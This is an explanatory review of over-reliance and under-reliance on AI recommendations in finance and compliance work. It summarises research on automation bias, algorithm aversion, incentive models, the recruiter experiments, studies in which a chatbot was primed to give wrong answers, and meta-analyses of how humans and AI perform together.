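# Over-trust in AI recommendations and professional judgement in finance, compliance and other regulated work

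## What relying on AI means in a regulated job

Banks, insurers, accountancy firms and other regulated businesses increasingly show AI recommendations to the employees who make decisions. The employee and the firm remain answerable for the result whether or not the employee follows the recommendation. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers disagree about which does more damage in practice.

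When a loan officer opens a small business's application, the screen may already show a recommended decision, loan amount and interest rate, which a model has computed from the applicant's accounts and credit record. The officer can accept all three with a click, or she can phone the owner and learn that the lawsuit on the record was a dispute with a former landlord that has since ended. Knowledge like this, which is hard to record as data, is called soft information, and the model's inputs don't include it.

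An anti-money-laundering analyst works through a queue of alerts, which are transactions or customers that monitoring software has flagged, and has to clear or escalate each one. An AI system has ranked the queue by risk and written a short summary of each case. The analyst can rely on the summary, which takes seconds to read, or check the underlying transactions, which may take half an hour.

Both desks have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the AI output before it takes effect. The work is regulated because a named individual or firm answers for it, though the exact legal duties of oversight vary. Machado (2026) gave the supervisors' position in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech for the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks. He said that "AI does not dilute responsibility." He also described a problem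 that supervisors repeatedly find, in which IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions each own part of the system but nobody clearly answers for the whole.

Inspectors read the records afterwards, so the officer has to leave reasons on file. But an approval, a name and a date look the same whether she spent an hour on the case or four seconds. Her mistakes also come to light slowly or not at all. A bad loan can take years to default. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused goes elsewhere, and nobody at the bank finds out whether he would have repaid. If an analyst clears an alert about a money launderer, the bank may never learn of the mistake, because the launderer has no reason to report it.

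### Trust, reliance and the habits behind them

Relying on an AI system means acting on its output. This is different from trust, which is an attitude towards the system, although "over-trust" is the everyday word for the problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argue that researchers should measure trust and reliance separately, because people can express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

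People may also rely on a system they don't trust. An analyst may think the AI's risk ranking is poor and still work from the top of it because his team has a target to meet. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system. A bank that surveys staff about their confidence in a new tool therefore doesn't learn much about whether anyone is checking it.

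Three further terms name tendencies that can produce bad reliance:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The loan officer reads the accounts, but she reads them with "approve" already on the screen and never really asks whether she would have approved.
- **Automation complacency** is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. After months of accurate summaries, the analyst stops opening the transactions.
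- **Algorithm aversion** is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms human judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues mention past errors by the machine, and people's inflated view of their own ability, as possible sources of such under-reliance.

Seniority may not protect people from over-trusting AI. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They traced complacency and automation bias partly to attention and found both in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings give reason to doubt that experienced lenders or analysts are immune, but the review long predates case summaries written by language models and gives no estimate of how often these professionals go wrong.

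Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as clearing an alert that the system rated low risk when the customer was in fact laundering money. An error of omission is missing something the system did not flag, as when an AI summary leaves out a second account through which most of the money moved and the analyst does not look for one. Omissions are harder to study at work because there is no recommendation on file to compare with the truth.

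### Counting good and bad reliance

When an AI makes a recommendation, it matters whether the recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. An override is a human decision that differs from the recommendation. The table includes invented counts for a reviewer who handles 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
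|---|---|---|
| **AI right (950)** | Appropriate reliance: 930 | Under-reliance: 20 |
| **AI wrong (50)** | Over-reliance: 30 | Correction: 20 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The other 60% is over-reliance. The needless override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. That is under-reliance expressed as a rate. (With amounts instead of yes-or-no answers, an override can replace one wrong figure with another, and then it does not count as a catch.)

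A firm's system will usually report a simpler measure, the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations that reviewers override. This rate cannot distinguish careful review from overriding at random. This reviewer's rate is 4%, but a colleague who overrode 40 recommendations at random would have the same rate, and would on average catch two of the 50 errors while overriding 38 correct recommendations.

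Accuracy has its own blind spot. The first reviewer ends the month with 950 correct decisions out of 1,000, exactly what the firm would have got by accepting every recommendation unread: she repaired 20 and broke 20. In general, if the AI is right with probability p, and the reviewer has catch rate c and needless override rate n, her final accuracy is

p(1 − n) + (1 − p)c

and review beats the AI alone only when (1 − p)c is greater than pn. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the needless override rate. The better the model, the steeper that requirement gets. This arithmetic treats all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are. A bank might gladly accept twenty needless escalations as the price of stopping one laundering network.

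To fill in the table, a firm has to know which recommendations were wrong, and in live work it finds out late or never. One way around this is to place seeded errors, which are cases with a recommendation the firm knows is wrong, in the normal workflow and measure how often staff catch them.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, but the table classifies advice only as right or wrong. A summary with nine accurate sentences and one false one can't be placed in either row until somebody decides whether the false sentence mattered.

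### Why agreement is not over-reliance

The reviewer in the table agreed with the AI in 960 of 1,000 cases, and in 930 of those the AI's recommendation was right. Careful reviewers and reviewers who check nothing will both usually agree with an accurate system, so a high agreement rate alone does not show whether she was rubber-stamping.

A person can agree with a wrong AI recommendation without being influenced by it. Suppose an analyst would have cleared an alert on his own, the AI also recommends clearing it, and both are wrong. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers classify this case differently. What they call the traditional view counts it as over-reliance because the analyst accepted bad advice. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not, because the advice did not change his decision. Ten of the 22 experiments used the first approach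 and ten used the second, so two published over-reliance rates may not measure the same thing.

Each approach suits a different purpose. A firm that wants to know whether human review stops errors needs the catch rate, regardless of who the errors originated with. Finding out whether the AI is leading people astray requires knowing what they would have decided without it. Experimenters learn this by asking for a first decision, showing the advice, and then asking for a final decision. This sequence yields two standard measures.

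For choices, the switch fraction is the number of decisions a person switched to agree with the AI, divided by the number on which they first disagreed with it. An officer who initially disagrees with the system on 50 applications and switches to its answer on 35 has a switch fraction of 0.7.

For amounts the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

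If the officer first sets a credit limit of 20,000, the AI advises 30,000 and she settles on 28,000, she has moved 8,000 of a possible 10,000, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because the possible movement is zero.

Both measures show how much the AI influenced the officer's decision, but not whether that influence was good. If the client can comfortably carry 30,000, a score of 0.8 means the officer relied on the AI slightly too little. If 20,000 was the prudent limit, the same score means the officer made a serious mistake.

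Both also depend on knowing the person's first judgement, which is rarely recorded in ordinary work. A loan officer sees the recommendation as soon as the file opens, and never writes down their own figure of 20,000. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the step-by-step sequence and 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from novices doing a task in an order that most professionals do not follow.

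### How far AI has spread in finance

More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI, according to Machado. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the remaining 8% are testing or discussing it. The EBA lists creditworthiness assessment and anti-money-laundering work among the uses, but gives no figure for how many compliance teams have such tools.

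A bank that uses AI does not necessarily use it for lending decisions. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten of the 13 used it for credit scoring, and according to the ECB those ten made up about 67% of the large banks reporting that use in production. That would imply a total of roughly 15, compared with about 110 large banks that supplied data in 2024. The same calculation for fraud detection gives a little under 40. Participants told the supervisors that people oversee high-risk decisions and real-time fraud alerts and can step in when necessary. The workshops did not measure whether those people catch mistakes.

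The most recent British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators warn that the comparison is limited because the surveys differed in respondents and scope.

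A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, software that can carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Of these firms, 80% used agents to support decisions and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. Only 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected, even within a year, to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Most of these firms still intend to have a person decide whether to act on an AI recommendation when the decision is sensitive.

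Some people think the danger in having professionals review AI recommendations is that they gradually stop checking a system that is usually right. Others think reviewers do more harm by overriding good models than by deferring to them. A third view is that no individual reviewer, however careful, can carry the responsibility that firms and regulators place on the role.

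## The view that people stop checking AI that is usually right

Checking an AI recommendation takes time, and if the AI is usually right, most checks find nothing. People who hold this view expect reviewers to check less as a result, and to continue doing so as long as nothing seems to go wrong. A better model would then make fewer errors, but its reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

Psychologists mostly attribute the lack of checking to attention drifting away from a reliable system, which the reviewer doesn't choose and may not notice. Economists describe a reviewer who has decided, often correctly, that checking isn't worth her effort. Both explanations could apply to the same loan officer at the same time.

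### Attention drifts away from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Compliance desks fit this description. An analyst may have a queue to clear, a colleague waiting for an answer and a report due at four, and someone will complain if he neglects any of them. If the AI's case summaries have been fine all month, he can stop checking them without anyone complaining.

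On this account, someone who stops checking AI that is usually right is putting his attention where it seems to do the most good, rather than being lazy. This may be why complacency affected experts as well as novices, and why simple practice didn't eliminate it, since practice with a reliable system mostly consists of watching it be right.

Parasuraman and Manzey put these findings into a model with a feedback loop. It starts with a person's readiness to rely on the system, which depends partly on the person and partly on how reliable and consistent the system has been. When the workload is heavy, the person's attention moves elsewhere. The person checks the raw information less often, or looks at it without properly weighing it against the recommendation. Because the system is usually right, nothing goes wrong, and the person becomes a little readier to rely on it and monitors it a little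 less next time.

The loop can also reverse if the system fails and the person notices, because trust then falls and monitoring recovers. But an error that nobody notices has the same effect on trust as a correct recommendation, because in both cases the person sees nothing go wrong. A pilot usually finds out within minutes that an autopilot has failed, but an analyst who cleared a money launderer may never find out, so errors in the analyst's job may rarely reduce trust.

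Rare errors make this worse. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens points out that if a system fails 0.1% of the time across all its users, a typical user will never see it fail. An analyst who clears 20 alerts a day would meet such an error about once every ten weeks, and would have to recognise it to learn from it.

Wickens, a psychologist who has studied automation in aviation for decades, also compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of a job a system takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. On that reasoning, a screen that shows the loan officer a finished decision, amount and interest rate is riskier than one that only highlights odd entries in the accounts. People who receive a finished decision look less at the data behind it and understand less of what the system is doing when it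 goes wrong.

Much of this research comes from cockpits and control rooms, where operators monitor a process that runs on its own. A loan officer has to open each file and act on it, so she can't ignore a case entirely, but she can still act without reading the accounts. It is uncertain how far the older findings apply to her, but the feedback loop that leads people to stop checking a reliable system doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft.

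People who use current AI tools say they sometimes check less on purpose and sometimes without noticing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some knew they were checking less and thought the task didn't warrant more. Others noticed only afterwards. One recalled that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The same person could choose to check less in one situation and do so without noticing in another.

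### When it pays the worker not to check

The deliberate choice is easier to express mathematically. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua built a small model of a recruiter deciding whether to hire a candidate, which would fit a loan officer just as well. A candidate is good (q = 1) with probability p and bad (q = 0) otherwise. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high, with probability density a·s^(a−1), and bad ones low, with density a·(1−s)^(a−1).

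The number a is the precision of the AI. At a = 1 the scores are pure noise. As a grows, good candidates bunch near 1 and bad ones near 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter uses Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the candidate is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

This is the posterior, P. The recruiter can now go with the AI, or she can check, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort that reduces her gain by C. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. If she checks, she gets 1 − C for certain, and if she doesn't, she gets on average the larger of P and 1 − P. So she checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C, that is, when she is still unsure enough after seeing the AI's recommendation.

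Take even prior odds (p = 0.5) and an effort cost of 0.2. When a = 2 the algebra is kind, because the posterior equals the score. The recruiter checks every candidate who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of them, and accepts the AI's verdict on the rest. A good candidate has a 4% chance of scoring below 0.2, and a bad one has a 4% chance of scoring above 0.8, so 4% of her decisions are wrong. The same steps for three levels of precision give this:

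| Precision a | AI alone errs | Worker checks | Worker with AI errs | Catch rate | Worker's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 1.4% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 70% | 0.91 |

The decisions get worse from the first row to the second, even though the AI improves. The share of unchecked cases that are wrong falls from about 14% at a = 1.5 to 10% at a = 2, but the recruiter now leaves 40% of cases unchecked, up from 10%. By the third row the AI has improved enough for errors to start falling again, but they fall slowly. The recruiter and the AI together return to their original 1.4% error rate only when a reaches about 4.75, by which point the AI alone would be wrong less than 4% of the time.

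The last column shows why it is hard to persuade people to keep checking. The recruiter's net payoff, her accuracy minus the effort she spends, increases with each row. She makes more mistakes at a = 2 than at a = 1.5, but the effort she saves leaves her better off overall. Her employer bears the cost of the mistakes and gains nothing from the saved effort. Because she has made no error of reasoning, a training course on automation bias would have nothing to correct.

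A firm could try to pay an analyst to care more. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose checking takes effort that the analyst values at £5, and always finds the error if there is one. The analyst will check only if the bonus for a correct decision, multiplied by the chance that the AI is wrong, is at least £5. The bonus must therefore be at least £100 per decision if the AI errs once in 20 cases, and at least £5,000 if it errs once in 1,000.

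Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". The later section on safeguards covers what firms can do besides paying a bonus for being right. But a bank that only tells its reviewers they are accountable for errors has much the same problem as the firm with the bonus, because the rarer errors are, the less reason the threat gives reviewers to check any single file.

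### What the model assumes

Dell'Acqua's result depends on effort always producing the right answer, an explicit assumption he makes for simplicity. Oddly, this means that a recruiter with a useless AI (a = 1) checks everybody and makes no mistakes, so almost any other AI looks worse.

He says that a more realistic version would keep the tension but change its shape, and the calculations support this. When human checking is less reliable, less accuracy is lost when people stop checking. If a careful look gives the right answer only nine times in ten, and everything else stays the same, the recruiter checks only when the AI leaves her less than 70% sure. An AI with a = 1.5 still does some harm, raising errors from 10% with a useless AI to about 13%. Errors are still about 13% at a = 2, but by a = 3 they are below 8%, which is better than she could have done alone.

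The same assumption leads to Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that algorithm aversion makes decisions more accurate. A recruiter who underrates the AI checks more often, and in Dell'Acqua's model a check can't do harm. He notes that this leaves out recruiters who wrongly think they are more accurate than the AI and overrule it. People who worry mainly about needless overrides think such recruiters are typical.

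In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a newer model and reach a different conclusion about who is at risk. They also study a worker who divides her effort according to how good she thinks the AI is. In their model, a better AI always improves joint performance if she judges it accurately. If she underrates it, performance still improves, but more slowly. A better AI can reduce performance only if she overrates it, because she then withdraws too much effort.

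Dell'Acqua's recruiter judges the AI perfectly, and her decisions still get worse. This conflicts less than it seems to with Qi and Wang's result, because the two models measure different outcomes. Dell'Acqua's recruiter has a fixed number of cases, so when she saves effort she works less. Qi and Wang's worker has limited capacity and uses the saved effort to take on more projects, and they measure the total she achieves. A compliance team that checks each alert less and clears more alerts could therefore be doing better by Qi and Wang's measure and worse by Dell'Acqua's. A bank that mainly fears missing a single money-laundering network should care more about the share of decisions that are wrong than about the total number that are right.

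### The recruiters' experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing platform at an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' numeracy, so he knew the right answer for every candidate, which is rarely possible in hiring.

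He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI. The other three had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters assessed the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and learned after each of these twelve whether they had been right. He analysed their decisions on the remaining 32, for which they got no feedback. Removing 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check left 5,184 decisions.

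Recruiters responded to the quality of their AI, following the perfect one in about 85% of cases, the better imperfect one in 74% and the weaker one in 53%. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on an application, and the weaker AI added about 10 seconds, a large and statistically significant difference. Recruiters with the two imperfect AIs did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to uncover more of a CV.

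He measured accuracy in two ways. The first was whether each decision was right. Recruiters with the weaker AI were correct more often than those with the better AI, by about one percentage point. The p-value was about 0.5, so a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. The second measure was a score from 1 to 10 that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

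The HBS AI Institute at Harvard presents the study as foundational research, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites it for the claim that recruiters with better AI performed worse. Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* goes further, saying they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's own estimates, the recruiters with better AI were about two points ahead of those with none, though that gap could also be due to chance.

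### Collins's objection

In his blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) converted the published estimates into accuracy rates. By his reading, the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, so the recruiters who used it lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. Those with the weaker AI were only as accurate as it was by itself, so the extra time they spent did not improve on its results.

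Collins concludes that the recruiters with the better AI didn't defer to it enough. They would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. For simple prediction tasks like this one, he would take people out of the process rather than try to keep them attentive. He hasn't seen a figure for the AI's own performance on the 10-point confidence score, but says he would be very surprised if it didn't beat the recruiters there too.

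The follow rates allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. If recruiters followed the better AI 74% of the time and were right 74.4% of the time, they must have caught about half of its errors and needlessly overridden a little over a fifth of its correct recommendations. Since the correct recommendations were far more numerous, the second figure swamped the first. (The same sum for the weaker AI gives a catch rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so at least one of the published figures for that group needs caution.)

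The group with the perfect AI also fits Collins's case better than Dell'Acqua's. Dell'Acqua had told these recruiters that the AI's recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, so if people stop checking when AI is good enough, this group should have checked very little. They still spent about 19 seconds on each application, hardly less than recruiters with no AI, and departed from its advice in 15% of cases.

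Collins also objects to the design, because the two imperfect AIs differed in their descriptions as well as their accuracy. The better one was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the company was "very pleased" with it. The weaker one had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, and the company was "pleased". Any of these phrases might have changed how hard people worked, and Collins suspects that the wording affected effort more than the percentages did. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

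The recruiters had some direct experience of their AI from the eight practice cases with feedback. But in eight cases, an AI that is 85% accurate makes about one mistake and one that is 75% accurate makes two, so most of what they believed about it probably came from the instructions. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, since the treatment was weak and the p-value only just reached 0.05. He is more hopeful that the difference in time would.

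The extra ten seconds that recruiters spent with the weaker AI are good evidence that professionals check harder when they believe their AI is worse, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts. But recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is no clear sign that the better AI made them less careful. The theory's other claim, that a better AI leads to worse decisions, has very little support here.

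Dell'Acqua also reports that experienced recruiters drove the effect. They gained about three points from the weaker AI and one from the better AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing from the weaker AI and two and a half points from the better one. These subgroups are small, and he counted recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had a lot of experience. He also writes in his abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they learned to work with it, but their lead over recruiters with no AI was about the same in both halves of the scored task. An hour's work can't show whether checking declines over months and years, a question that a later section covers.

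### Following an AI that is wrong half the time

A different kind of experiment gives better evidence that people accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles and, in most cases, a chatbot they could consult. Puzzles of this kind have a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. The three experiments collected 9,593 trials from 1,372 people.

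In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was primed to be right and 31.5% when it was primed to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time.

The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. For a bank, this may be the most worrying result of the three experiments, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

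The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without AI fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. The time limit also lowered accuracy among people who used the chatbot regularly, but much less than the chatbot's errors did. Correct AI advice can make up for time pressure, but wrong advice does the most harm when people are rushed. Under the time limit, regular users solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

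In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. So people can get better at rejecting wrong answers without becoming more suspicious of AI in general. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most analysts get neither, and feedback would be harder to provide than money. Even with both, people solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the AI was wrong, while equally motivated people solved 64.2% without AI.

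Shaw and Nave call the underlying behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. Participants followed the chatbot's answer in 73% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

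That count probably overstates how many people had stopped thinking, because it includes anyone who would have given the same wrong answer unaided. The wrong advice was always the intuitive answer, and more than half of the unaided answers were also wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the safer measure of harm, because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned the people it compares.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when the AI had low confidence in its answer, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% if it was wrong, so they were poor at telling the two apart. Yet on the questions the AI got wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

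Shaw and Nave's experiments also don't directly test this view. Their chatbot was right about half the time, so it had no good record that could make participants less careful. Participants' trust in AI came from before the experiments, and those who trusted it more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. The experiments show how readily people accept a fluent wrong answer, but they don't show people checking less after a run of correct ones. Participants solved puzzles in single sessions, with no professional duty to check and no client to lose. Shaw and Nave call for studies of repeated use outside the laboratory.

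The average results with the chatbot were also better than the word "surrender" implies. People solved about 51% of the puzzles with an AI that was wrong half the time, against 46% without it. If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, access to it would help them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the business school's account of the research, accepts that deferring to a more accurate AI on a well-defined task may be entirely rational.

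Evidence from medicine suggests that professional training offers some protection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy was roughly 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. The more experienced radiologists also lost accuracy, but less of it.

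## The view that overriding a good model does more harm

The radiologists in Dratsch's study lost accuracy by following an AI that was wrong. But when an AI is usually right, its users have far more chances to go wrong by ignoring it, and some people think this is the larger danger. They argue that if a model predicts better than the professional who reviews its recommendations, she will usually be wrong when she overrides it, and telling her to be more sceptical will lead her to make more mistakes. Collins's point that the recruiters should have accepted every recommendation is a recent version of an argument that psychologists have made since the 1950s.

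### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with formulas that combine the facts of each case in the same way every time. The predictions included whether a prisoner would violate parole and whether a student would do well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion* that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and the formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl said that no more than 5% of those studies favoured the expert.

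Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explained that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

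Even a simple formula can predict better than expert judgement. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them as students (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Only 23 students had usable committee ratings. A formula fitted to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. A formula that put the same three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally reached 0.48.

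Experts also contradict themselves. A loan officer may treat the same set of accounts differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, while a formula treats them the same way every time. Dawes reports that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert. Libby's study of bank loan officers seemed to be an exception. He asked 43 officers to pick out the 30 firms in a set of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgements managed 72%. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some very lopsided financial ratios, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they were based on. This is the closest of Dawes's examples to the work of a bank, and even after the correction the officers were not badly beaten.

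### Why people abandon a model that errs

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people resist good formulas because they give up on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, each participant saw the model's results on 15 applicants, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay for the next ten applicants would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

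The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and nearly twice as large in a task about airline traffic. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In the first experiment, people who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen nothing. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. People who had seen the model's results were also less likely to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so a high opinion of their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

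In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, was 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to have their bonus determined by an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of one of these experiments, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

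The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model fail also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. People seem to start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them when they notice errors.

Algorithm aversion is less likely where people rarely see the AI's mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people often wait years to learn whether a financial forecast was right. An anti-money-laundering analyst who never finds out which alerts the AI got wrong has less reason to turn against it than a loan officer who can see at a glance that the model has misread a lawsuit.

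People who like an algorithm may also give its advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues told one group that the algorithm's advice combined estimates from 314 people. That should have persuaded them to adopt it almost completely, but they moved only about a third of the way towards it. In addition, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of ordinary people who had the same algorithmic advice. This is a reason not to assume that professionals will defer, though the comparison covers only three forecasting questions.

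### People and AI deciding together

These experiments mostly tested whether people would choose or follow an algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

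| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

The last row is the strongest general evidence for this view. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, the two together usually did worse than the AI, and in more than 95% of the systems the person had the final say. In one experiment Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

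If the law requires a person to make a decision, a bank can't hand it to the AI, even if the AI performs better alone. The useful comparison is then between people working with AI and people working without it, and the AI helped considerably. The results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments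 tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants.

The objection is reasonable, but banks can take little reassurance from it. Berger and colleagues say that people learn less from feedback when it is late or noisy, and a loan officer may wait years for feedback on a decision. Her job resembles the experiments without feedback, which had worse results.

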